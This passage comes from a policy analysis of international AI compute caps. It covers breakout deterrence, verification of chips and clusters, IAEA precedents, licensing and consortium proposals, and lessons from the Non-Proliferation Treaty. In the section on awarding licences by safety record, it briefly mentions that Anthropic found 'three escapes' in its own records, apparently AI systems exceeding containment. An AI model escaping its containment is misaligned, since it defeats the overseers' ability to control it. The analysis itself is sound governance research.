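
Having many capable rivals could also make breakout less attractive by shortening the violator's lead. Suppose a state with 500,000 chips starts a 58-day run, and its rivals take 30 days to notice and respond. A rival with equally good methods and 500,000 chips would finish 30 days after the violator, while one with 100,000 would finish 262 days after it.

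The nuclear disarmament advocate Jonathan Schell proposed something similar in *The Abolition* (1984). Nuclear powers would dismantle their warheads but keep the ability to rebuild them, so any attacker would still have to fear retaliation. But a crisis could start a race to rebuild, with each state afraid of being last. Under a compute cap, such a race could end with many states holding models above the ceiling, and catch-up would determine how many could join.

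### Threatening a violator's chips

Governments could also deter a breakout by threatening to destroy the chips it depends on. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* builds this threat into its agreement and calls it mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, so that each could quickly destroy the other's. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival government to keep running. If either side saw the other break the agreement, it would stop the messages and attack the data centres.

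Forethought doubts that the threat would work. The victim would have to detect the violation and destroy the chips within days, or the violator might already have the model it wanted. Even a government able to attack might decide not to for fear of retaliation, since both sides would then lose their data centres. Under nuclear mutually assured destruction, that fear deters the first attack, but here it would discourage the victim from punishing the violator. The victim would also have to destroy chip factories and much of the new industry run by AI to stop a quick recovery.

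China would have a further reason to hesitate, because carrying out the threat would leave it with a tenth as much compute as the United States, down from more than half. In the scenario's 2040, China has 20% of the world's active compute and the United States has 35%. Both also keep older chips in storage, where an attack can't reach them, but China owns only 8% of those and the United States owns 80%. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems launch the attack without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy.

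Catch-up makes the arrangement even harder. With two parties, each only needs to be able to reach the other's data centres. If Europe also caught up to the frontier, Forethought expects that some of its data centres would be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States could then no longer stop a European breakout alone and would have to trust China to help. China and Europe could also break the agreement together. If each of thirty states had to be able to threaten all the others, they would need 870 separate threats, and a state might do nothing because it counted on its neighbours to act.

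Another proposal, called mutual assured AI malfunction, holds that once states understand what advanced AI means for their security, they will sabotage any rival project that threatens them, and that fear of sabotage will discourage anyone from trying for dominance. It needs no agreement about where to put data centres. More latent states would mean more projects to watch and more governments able to sabotage them. A state whose cluster failed might not know whether the cause was sabotage or an accident, or which rival was responsible, and might blame the wrong rival.

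Attacking a country's facilities can leave inspectors with less access, as happened in Iran. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the June 2025 attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known operating enrichment plants. But by November 2026, Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites or see another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while it faced military threats. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) adds that the agency can no longer establish the size or location of Iran's uranium stockpile.

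The attacks probably lengthened Iran's breakout time, but they also made it much harder for outsiders to measure. Bombing data centres could likewise make chips harder to count, and it would not destroy copies of the weights held elsewhere.

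## How verification work grows with the number of parties and sites

A cap can deter a breakout only if inspectors detect a forbidden training run while other states still have time to respond. They must therefore know where existing AI chips are, what the large clusters are computing, where newly made chips go, and whether anyone has an undeclared site.

Catch-up hardly affects the work of tracking new chips. They come from a handful of factories, and inspectors there do about the same job whether three developers have reached the ceiling or thirty. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if this tracking works, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once in each state, when it joins the treaty, because no new chips can reach hidden sites afterwards. The other tasks grow with the number of places where chips are or might be.

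### Locating chips and accounting for their use

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose tracking chips and relying less on spotting secret buildings. Inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Later, servers around the world could locate chips by sending them signals and timing the replies. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 km of the server. This method would spare owners a visit and reveal only roughly where a chip is, but it probably requires more secure chips than today's.

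Scher and Thiergart suggest using compute accounting to check what a known cluster is computing. The owner keeps a register of everything its chips do, and inspectors confirm parts of it, for example by rerunning some of the declared work in a data centre that all parties trust. The owner then has to show that the remaining time was too short for a forbidden run. A cluster of 10,000 chips has 24 million chip-hours in 100 days. If inspectors can account for all but 500,000 of them, the unexplained time is enough for about 7 × 10²³ FLOP at the speeds used earlier, well below a cap of 10²⁵.

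Fourteen clusters with the same 2% gap would together have enough unexplained time for 10²⁵ FLOP, so inspectors need to account for more of the time at each site as the number of sites grows.

Inspectors can also limit what a cluster can do. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast internal connections and very slow external ones. Such a group could answer customers' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to the site but would not have to see any code.

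Undeclared sites are the hardest part of verification. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that searched satellite images for data centres. It found every one in its sample above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten think other states cannot fully rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state deliberately conceals them. One cluster of 100,000 would be below the limit of about 138,000 uninspected chips calculated earlier, but two would exceed it.

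### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how these methods fit together. It separates declared uses of computing, where inspectors check that a developer's report is true, from undeclared uses, where they check that the developer has left nothing out. It draws on earlier research and 18 expert interviews to describe six largely independent layers, each of which could verify compliance on its own if fully developed.

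| Layer | What it could establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | What each chip ran, from a protected record | Some versions are common, but treaty use needs more research and perhaps new chips |
| Devices that read traffic between chips | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | Some could fit existing chips, but the devices and analysis need development |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing done | Could fit existing chips, but the analysis has unsolved problems |
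| Whistleblower programmes | Any kind of violation that staff know about | Ready to set up, with uncertain results |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies in a developer's or state's account | Has precedents, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Any kind of violation, including hidden sites | Already exists, but other parties can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues studied agreements that cover the use of thousands of chips for several months. Five thousand chips running for two months perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, so their verification layers suit the higher of the proposed caps. A run just above MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could use far fewer chips or much less time, and inspectors would need finer methods to catch it.

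The verification layers that rely on people could start soonest. Baker and colleagues expect that the technical layers could still be evaded until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart think most of the mechanisms they reviewed need years of work, though they estimate that engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring processor in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Expert estimates for verification hardware in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

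Governments don't have to wait for verification technology to be ready, because inspectors with enough access can often do the same job. This is the main reason Scher and Thiergart are hopeful about verification. But a treaty that began soon would depend heavily on site visits, and each new site would add more work than it would once the technology was ready.

### States, developers and data centres

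"Thirty actors at the frontier" could mean thirty states, thirty developers or thirty groups of data centres, and the amount of verification work would be very different in each case. A state can have many developers, a developer can use data centres in several states, and a data centre can serve many developers.

Each developer adds training runs to check and staff to interview. Each data centre adds chips to count and cameras, seals and sensors to maintain. Each state adds a government that has to agree to inspections, a territory where chips could be hidden, and perhaps military sites it would rather not open. A new developer in a state that is already being inspected therefore adds much less work than one in a new state.

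The number of parties matters most if they inspect one another. With n parties there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair has to agree on access. In the next table, each party has 20 sites, and inspectors visit each site once a year.

| Parties | Pairs | Sites | Visits if each party inspects all the others | Visits by one central inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 | 45 | 200 | 1,800 | 200 |
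| 30 | 435 | 600 | 17,400 | 600 |

With 30 parties, each data centre would receive a foreign delegation about every 13 days, and any of the 29 delegations might try to learn its secrets. A central inspectorate avoids this, and its work grows roughly in line with the number of sites. But every party then has to trust inspectors it doesn't control.

MIRI's draft treaty is a compromise between the two. Only American and Chinese inspectors approve large runs, so the number of approvals stays at two no matter how many states join, but the other members have to trust both powers.

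### False alarms and missed breaches

More sites also mean more mistakes. Suppose that each year one site in a thousand breaks the cap, and that inspectors miss 10% of these breaches and raise false alarms at 1% of the sites that obey the cap. All three rates are invented.

| Sites | False alarms a year | Real breaches a year | Missed breaches a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
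| 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 |

With 30 sites, inspectors raise a false alarm about once every three years and would probably never miss a breach during the treaty. With 1,000 sites, they raise ten false alarms a year and miss a breach about once a decade. With 10,000 sites, they miss a breach every year. In each case, about 11 out of 12 alarms are false, because compliant sites greatly outnumber violating ones.

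Governments would have time to investigate one puzzling alarm every three years, but if they got two a week, they might start to ignore them. A government that took every alarm seriously might accuse an innocent state or even break out of the cap itself.

A second, independent check with the same error rates would let governments choose which mistake to make less often. If inspectors accused a site only when both checks raised an alarm, false accusations at 1,000 sites would fall from ten a year to one a decade, but the share of breaches missed would rise from 10% to 19%. If inspectors acted on an alarm from either check, they would miss only 1% of breaches but would raise about 20 false alarms a year. A third or fourth check can reduce both kinds of mistake.

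Extra checks also take time. In the earlier example of a 58-day breakout, a three-week follow-up inspection would use up more than a third of the time available.

### How much work the IAEA does

The IAEA's nuclear inspections give a sense of the scale. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals and bought more than 2,800 satellite images. The IAEA reports that its field work covered more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations in 2024, so the 2025 total works out to a little over two verifications per location. Almost 850 people do this work, according to an IAEA brochure, and they spend more than 14,000 days a year in the field, or about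 11 days per location.

*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) provides €171.4 million for nuclear verification in 2026, excluding any voluntary contributions. That is 39% of the agency's operating budget, or about €132,000 per location.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. At the top of that range, a compute inspectorate would cover about as many sites as the IAEA and cost about €175 million a year at the IAEA's average cost per site. But a low cap might require inspectors to cover sites with as few as 100 H100s, which use about 0.1 megawatts. The same study estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres were at least that large. Inspecting 30,000 sites would cost about €4 billion a year and take 23 times as many days in the field as the IAEA now spends.

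The comparison is rough. Many data centres have no AI chips, and inspectors could drop those from the list after checking them, but a large AI cluster might need inspectors all year. Companies have also built many more data centres since 2023.

The industry could afford even €4 billion, since Anthropic alone spent roughly twice as much on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Finding enough inspectors who understand AI clusters and persuading governments to keep paying them would probably be harder. The IAEA's members froze its 2026 budget at the 2025 level, with no allowance for inflation, although they knew demand for its work was rising. If the members of a compute treaty did the same while followers caught up, each site would get fewer visits every year.

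### How the IAEA concentrates its effort

The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains how the agency decides where to send inspectors. For each state, staff list the possible routes to nuclear material for a bomb and estimate how long each would take. They class a route as near term if it would take two years or less, medium term if between two and five, and long term if five or more. Shorter routes and those that involve more sensitive material get more frequent and intensive checks.

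By mid-2025 the IAEA had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states, and the expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell in almost all of them. Equipment also saves labour. For example, review software now reduces the time inspectors spend on camera footage at seven facilities in Canada.

Compute inspectors could rank states by breakout time in the same way, but they would need a finer scale. By the formula in the previous section, any state with more than about 40,000 chips could train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP in under two years, so the IAEA's scale would put all such states in its most urgent class. A useful ranking for AI would have to distinguish states that need a week from those that need three months or a year.

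At the end of June 2025, 99 states with very little nuclear material had a "small quantities protocol", which reduces the checks they face. A compute treaty could offer something similar to states with few chips, so that adding them would create little verification work. But the original protocol, from 1974, suspended the IAEA's right to inspect these states. The IAEA's board decided in 2005 that this was a weakness and approved a stricter text, yet 13 states still had the old version twenty years later. A treaty that exempts small holders of chips should therefore keep the right to inspect them from the start, because they may not agree to it later.

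The IAEA also finds it much easier to check declared nuclear material than to rule out undeclared material. Of the 190 states it covered in 2024, it reached a conclusion about 175. It was confident that all nuclear material, declared or not, was in peaceful use in only 75 of them. Another 61 had accepted its widest inspection powers, but it could vouch only for their declared material because it had not finished assessing whether they had any undeclared material. Inspectors of a compute cap would probably have the same trouble, since a state can show what is at a declared site more easily than it can prove that it has no undeclared sites.

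The nuclear system is a weaker precedent for inspecting the leaders. In the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, the IAEA checks only selected facilities. Under a compute cap, those two countries would need the closest inspection because they have most of the chips. Barnett points to the START treaties as a better precedent, because the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust, but the treaties covered only two states.

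### Sharing a few monitored data centres

Developers can catch up without adding sites to inspect, because a late entrant can rent chips. If thirty developers used the same thirty data centres that three developers use now, inspectors would have more training runs to check but no more buildings to visit. Barnett recommends that governments limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage remote access instead, which would keep the chips in a few large data centres while letting many people use them. Scher and Thiergart add that concentrating chips reduces the number of governments whose cooperation is essential.

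Shared sites have other advantages. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if inspectors could not tell whether the chips in a large data centre complied with the rules, the operator could switch them all off from one place. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests that several parties build and guard neutral data centres together, so that they could check sensitive work there without exposing national secrets. It also describes a system in which developers report a large run in advance and the company renting out the chips confirms the report before giving access, which would take over part of the inspectors' work.

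A hypothetical budget shows how much inspection work sharing could save. Suppose each state requires 400 inspector-days a year, mainly to look for undeclared chips, each developer 100, and each data centre 50.

| Situation | States | Developers | Data centres | Inspector-days a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before catch-up | 3 | 3 | 30 | 3,000 |
| Late entrants build at home | 30 | 30 | 300 | 30,000 |
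| Late entrants use the original data centres | 30 | 30 | 30 | 16,500 |
| All thirty developers are in the original three states | 3 | 30 | 30 | 5,700 |

If developers from 27 more states built their own data centres, the work would rise tenfold. If they shared the existing sites instead, that total would fall by nearly half, and most of the remaining work would be searching for hidden chips in thirty states. If inspectors could also trust that the 27 new states had few chips of their own, and spent only 50 days on each, the total would fall to 7,050 days. The budget optimistically assumes that a busier data centre takes no extra work to inspect.

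Late entrants may still want their own data centres rather than share sites abroad, because a host could cut them off in a dispute and their governments may not want to explain to voters why the jobs and equipment went elsewhere. Several are already planning very large data centres. If they agreed to share sites, they would probably ask for a guaranteed right to use the chips.

### Chips and states outside the system

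Sharing also saves little if many chips are already elsewhere. Barnett accepts that relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power, but warns that a small share of a large stock can be enough for a forbidden run. The number of chips in smaller countries is growing quickly, and inspectors may have no sales records with which to trace smuggled ones. States that expect a treaty may also stockpile chips before it takes effect. Barnett thinks governments could still recover chips from hidden sites if they had enough political support, but that very wide distribution may be impossible to reverse.

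Outsiders know less about where chips are than about who owns them. Epoch AI traced most of the world's frontier AI chips to their owners, but its separate search for large data centres identified the buildings for only 15%. That search covered only sites visible in public sources, and inspectors with access to company records could find many more. Of the 4.5 million chips not linked to a company, Epoch AI attributed about 1.1 million to China and the rest to a mixture of smaller firms and unknown owners. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only MIRI's draft treaty would require states to move their chips into monitored facilities.

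Even if a government carefully counted the chips in its military data centres and kept them within the rules, rivals would want to check for themselves. Barnett suggests that satellite images, electricity supplies and chip sales records could provide some evidence without a full inspection. If thirty states each kept a few military sites closed to inspectors, the inspectors would have to rely on this weaker evidence at dozens of sites, and their rate of false alarms would probably rise.

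Some states may refuse inspection altogether. Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might contain a few such states, but tracking could fail if they had enough chips. He also warns that a world with more centres of power would be harder to organise. A treaty today could begin with the United States and China, each bringing in its allies. This approach would work less well if more states had their own frontier AI and felt less need to follow either power.

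Inspectors can also lose access after a state has joined. In February 2026 the IAEA stopped all field verification in Iran because of the war, and by early June it had resumed only one routine inspection, at the Bushehr nuclear power plant (IAEA, 2026). If inspectors lost access to a large AI cluster for as long, its owner could finish a forbidden training run before they returned. A treaty could require the owner to shut down the chips whenever inspectors had to leave, but other states would then need a way to confirm from outside that the cluster was off. Electricity use and heat would provide some evidence for a large data centre but might be inconclusive for a small one.

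## Limiting the number of licensed developers alongside the cap

Inspectors would have less to do if only a few developers trained near the ceiling, but a training-compute cap limits only the size of each run. The roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could complete about 2,500 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year at 40% of full speed, and the cap would allow hundreds of developers to share those runs.

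Miotti (2023) drafted a treaty of this kind in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. The draft bans models above 10²⁴ FLOP and obliges states to regulate those above 10²¹. Any number of developers may build models between the two thresholds if they show that they follow rules on matters such as information security and outside audits. The draft is harder on the leaders than MIRI's in that it bans possessing and using models above the cap as well as developing them, so the leaders could not keep old models that latecomers may never match.

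A licence limit adds a second restriction. If L is the number of licences, the earlier rule for counting holders becomes

N = min(P, L) + C,

because at most L of the P actors able to pay for a run may train at the ceiling. In the earlier example with a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP, 205 actors could pay for a run and one more stole a copy. Five licences would cut the number of holders from 206 to six. But the limit does nothing to reduce C, and it may raise it, since developers that may not train have more reason to steal. If one licence holder published its weights, the limit would no longer keep the model from anyone.

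### Ways to restrict entry

Governments could restrict entry directly, by issuing a fixed number of licences, or indirectly, through control of computing, chips or a joint project.

| Instrument | Who decides | Who is shut out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for developers already at the ceiling (grandfathering) | Negotiators, when they choose a qualifying date | Everyone who reaches the ceiling later | Developers rush to qualify before the date |
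| Licences sold at auction | The highest bidders | Poorer states and smaller companies | Established developers buy licences to keep rivals out |
| Licences awarded by safety record | A regulator or panel of auditors | Newcomers, who have no record | Developers hide their accidents |
| National quotas | States in negotiation, then each government at home | States without a quota and companies out of favour | Growing states reject their old share |
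| A total compute budget | The body that divides the budget | Developers whose share is too small for a useful run | Owners pass off training as other work |
| A single consortium | Its member states | Every other developer | One theft or bad decision affects everyone |
| Chip sales only to approved states | The states that make chips and chip-making equipment | States that fail or refuse the conditions | Smuggling and home-made chips |

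Grandfathering is the easiest to negotiate, because the states with the most power to block a treaty give up the least. Choosing a cutoff date in the past prevents a rush to qualify, provided nobody anticipated the date.

Awarding licences by safety record seems fairer, but it could discourage developers from looking for safety failures. Anthropic found its three escapes only because it searched its own records. If each escape had counted against its licence, it would have had a reason not to search. A regulator would therefore have to penalise concealing an accident much more heavily than having one. Newcomers could build a record by training smaller models first, as in the staged entry described earlier.

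National quotas let each government choose its own developers, but they can also increase the number of licence holders. If thirty states each insisted on at least one licence as a matter of status, the treaty would give some of them a reason to build a frontier model they would not otherwise have built.

A compute budget limits the total amount of training. Suppose the parties allow 10²⁸ FLOP a year for all runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and cap each run at 10²⁶ FLOP. That allows 100 runs of the maximum size, but one developer could do them all, or 100 developers could do one each. The parties still need a rule for dividing the budget. If they let developers trade their shares, as companies trade permits for carbon emissions, the richest developers would probably buy most of them.

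### Flat caps and fixed ratios

In the first example, a flat cap of 100 units let the leader, Follower A and Follower B all converge on 100. A cap that preserved their ratios would hold them at 100, 30 and 10, or halve them to 50, 15 and 5. The leader would have less reason to refuse this kind of cap because it would keep its relative position, but the followers would have more reason to refuse it.

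The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 combined a cap on each ship with a quota for each navy. No new battleship could displace more than 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The treaty also allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Japan had wanted 70% of the American total but accepted 60% in return for a promise from the United States and Britain not to fortify most of their bases in the western Pacific any further.

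These quotas stopped the race to build battleships for more than a decade. But the treaty capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons without limiting the total, and the navies were soon competing to build as many large cruisers as they could. The United States, Britain and Japan closed this gap only in 1930, with another treaty. A training-compute cap has the same gap if it doesn't limit the number of developers.

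Some of Japan's naval leaders pointed out that the United States could outbuild Japan by far more than five to three in an open race, so the ratio protected Japan too. Others thought it humiliating, and by 1934 they had won the argument. Japan demanded equal limits, gave notice that December that it would withdraw, and left the treaty at the end of 1936. The next year it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed. Militarism and the conflict over Manchuria also drove Japan out. Still, a follower may leave a treaty that serves its material interests if the treaty also marks it as second-class.

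A ratio based on today's chips would be much more lopsided than the naval treaty's. The United States has seven to nine times as much AI compute as China, whereas the treaty allowed it only 1.67 times Japan's battleship tonnage. The naval quotas also had no formula for adjusting to economic growth, and an AI quota without one would go out of date much sooner.

A milder way to preserve ratios is to limit the share of compute each company may spend on making AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a limit of 15%. Companies would log every job their chips run, sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, and publish the totals after an independent audit. In the paper's invented example of a disclosure, capabilities research takes 64% of a company's compute and serving customers takes 19%.

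Suppose one company has a million chips, a second has 100,000 and a newcomer has 10,000. The table shows how long each would take to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP if it used all its research chips.

| Company's chips | With 64% for capabilities research | With 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 5 days | 19 days |
| 100,000 | 45 days | 193 days |
| 10,000 | 15 months | 5 years |

The limit slows each company by the same factor, so the largest keeps its tenfold advantage over the second. In practice the ratios could change, because a follower that already spends only 15% on research would lose nothing, and any company could still buy more chips. Combined with a flat training cap, the limit would delay catch-up without forbidding it.

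The version Lifland and colleagues suggest would be harder on newcomers. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety work that they publish, which leaves at most 5% for everything else. A newcomer with few customers would struggle to meet the 70% requirement.

Larsen and Dean see their limit as temporary. They estimate that it would delay an intelligence explosion by a year if it began in January 2027, and they want governments to use that year to agree on something more durable. They admit that nobody can define capabilities research precisely. American companies could probably tolerate some disputed cases, but rival states might see each one as cheating.

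### A single consortium

The most restrictive proposal would allow only one developer in the world. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, describe a consortium with a monopoly on advanced AI. Member states would enforce the monopoly by banning all other training runs above about 10²⁴ FLOP. Cloud companies would block forbidden runs, and members would track chips and deny them to states that refused to comply. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, add that a compute cap on everyone else would let the consortium do its research without being drawn into a race.

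MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, and try to redesign them so that it could prove them safe. It would make them more capable only after that, and slowly. Its researchers would work in one of the most secure facilities in the world, with no internet connection, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. Member states would share the benefits equally, starting with scientific results, which cost almost nothing to pass on.

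Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that a monopoly may make less progress, even on safety, than several groups with different ideas. They suggest that a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories could restore some variety but would weaken security. They would open the ban to many states but restrict the most sensitive research to a few people, because admitting researchers from every member state would also weaken security. They don't discuss whether governments would accept these arrangements.

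MAGIC would have a monopoly only above the cap, so developers below it could still catch up with one another. This doesn't matter much if models of 10²⁴ FLOP are harmless. Other proposals use more than one threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews a draft by Tolga Bilge that would allow only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory to train models above 10²³ FLOP and bar everyone, including the laboratory, from exceeding 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This draft comes closest to limiting the number of licensed developers under a cap, with a single licence.

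Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* offers a less equal version that the United States might find easier to accept. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project would follow the model of Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network, and would pay one or more companies to develop the AI. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later.

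The United States would own 52% of the project, the other eight founders together 15%, and later members up to 23%. The last 10% would belong to all countries in good standing, meaning those that had not attacked members or trained forbidden models. Votes would be proportional to ownership, so the United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes. If every share carried a vote, the United States and the other founders would together have 67%, just enough. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that the aim is to give other countries real influence over a few important decisions while the United States runs the project from day to day.

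Some safeguards don't depend on votes. Half the project's computing would be outside the United States, every founder's leader would have access to a switch that could shut down the data centres, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights.

Developers outside the project could freely train models using up to 10²⁷ FLOP. Today's most capable hacking models are very likely below that limit, so the project would do little to stop them from spreading. Its rule that only members could buy chips at least as good as the H100 would do more. Forethought concedes that the voting shares underrepresent most of the world's people. The note's author has become less sure that such a project is desirable, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI safe. Forethought does not currently plan to develop the idea further.

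### Chips for approved states

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes controlling entry through the supply of chips. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that met the safeguards of a new International AI Agency. A state that failed could try again after improving its regulation. The scheme would begin with a register of chips, which might require reports from as few as six companies. Chips made later could report their location or stop working without regular approval.

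The agreement needs few members to work because many steps in making AI chips depend on a single company. By comparison, between 6 and 59 manufacturers, depending on the item, can make the equipment whose export nuclear suppliers control. Belfield also argues that chips are hard to stockpile because new generations soon make them uncompetitive, but this is less true under a cap, since a state aiming at a fixed ceiling could use old chips and take longer.

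In principle any number of states could meet this condition for entry, but the chip-making states would decide which ones did. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, and expects objections from China and from large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Excluded states would also have more reason to smuggle chips, develop their own or find ways to train with less compute. But American export controls already create these incentives, and the agreement would at least give them a way to regain access.

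Belfield also proposes that the United States, its allies and leading companies train frontier models together. Belfield compares this allied project with a private one and a purely national one, and ranks it first for legitimacy, safety, and avoiding hostility, conflict and misuse. It ranks second to the national project for security and last for feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgements. The comparison leaves out a project that includes China, which Belfield considers neither feasible nor desirable.

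The financial case for this project is weaker under a cap. Belfield assumed the largest runs could reach 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030 and require hundreds of billions of dollars. At the rough price used earlier, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP costs about $1 billion, which several companies and many governments could each pay alone. The allies would need another reason to pool their work, such as security or a shared wish to limit the number of developers.

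### The two classes of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, is a form of grandfathering with compensation. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and every member, including the five nuclear-weapon states, promises to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

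India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. All three have nuclear weapons, though Israel has not confirmed it. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq and Libya ran secret weapons programmes while they were members.

Even so, the bomb has spread far less than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have it in the 1970s, and more than sixty years later nine do. South Africa dismantled its six weapons and joined the treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory. The treaty was not the only reason, because American alliances and pressure also restrained states such as West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. An AI treaty that kept comparable countries out of frontier development would probably need similar security guarantees.

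The other half of the bargain has disappointed many members. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but none of the five has disarmed. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty to ban nuclear weapons. Belfield expects critics to make the same complaint about the Secure Chips Agreement, that it unfairly divides states into those that may have a dangerous capability and those that may not.

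Peaceful technology also helped India build a bomb. The plutonium for its first nuclear explosion, in 1974, came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. AI suppliers can reduce this danger by selling access to a model that stays in their own data centre. But they can cut off that access in seconds, whereas a customer keeps a reactor even after a quarrel with its supplier. A promise of AI access is therefore worth less to the recipient than a promise of a reactor, unless the recipient has some protection against a cut-off.

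Nuclear power and nuclear weapons are also easier to separate than civil and dangerous AI. Japan could give up nuclear weapons and still generate as much nuclear electricity as it wanted. A state that gave up training models at the cap would have to buy its best AI from licence holders, and the same model might run both its factories and its cyber defences.

### What excluded AI states would need

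A state has reason to accept exclusion if the treaty offers it more than it could expect to gain by trying to catch up outside. Suppose a state would gain $20 billion a year from having a ceiling-level developer, has a 50% chance of building one outside the treaty, and would spend $4 billion a year trying. The attempt is worth 0.5 × 20 − 4 = $6 billion a year, so the treaty would have to provide at least that much in income, access and added safety. If chip controls cut the chance of success to 20%, the attempt would be worth nothing and the state would have little bargaining power. It might still refuse out of pride or fear of dependence, as Japan's navy did.

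Income alone is unlikely to be enough for large countries. Forethought would divide half of its proposed 10% share equally among countries in good standing and the other half by population. If the project made $100 billion a year in profit and 190 countries qualified, each would receive about $26 million plus roughly 60 cents per inhabitant. India would get about $900 million, or around 0.02% of its GDP. Iceland would get only slightly more than $26 million, but far more per person than India.

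Access to the models would usually be worth more. Excluded states would want the same models and prices as customers in the licence holders' own countries, a reserved amount of computing power, and some guarantee that political disputes would not interrupt their access to either. They might also ask for jointly controlled data centres on their territory. Forethought proposes that the project offer non-members access to the models it chooses to sell, a promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty, and a fair share of newly valuable resources. Forethought does not explain how a weak country could enforce these promises against the project.

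Recent American policy gives other governments reason to worry. According to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, the administration decided in July to choose which companies and other organisations could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that it is unclear whether the administration's framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A state would be unlikely to give up its own frontier AI in exchange for access that Washington could withdraw without explanation.

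The disarmament promise suggests another safeguard: setting a date in the treaty for widening access. For example, the number of licences could rise from three to six after ten years unless a large majority of members voted to delay the increase. With only a vague commitment, the licence holders could postpone wider access indefinitely. However, an automatic increase would go ahead even if safety had not improved, unless enough members voted in time to delay it.

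### Prices and lost innovation

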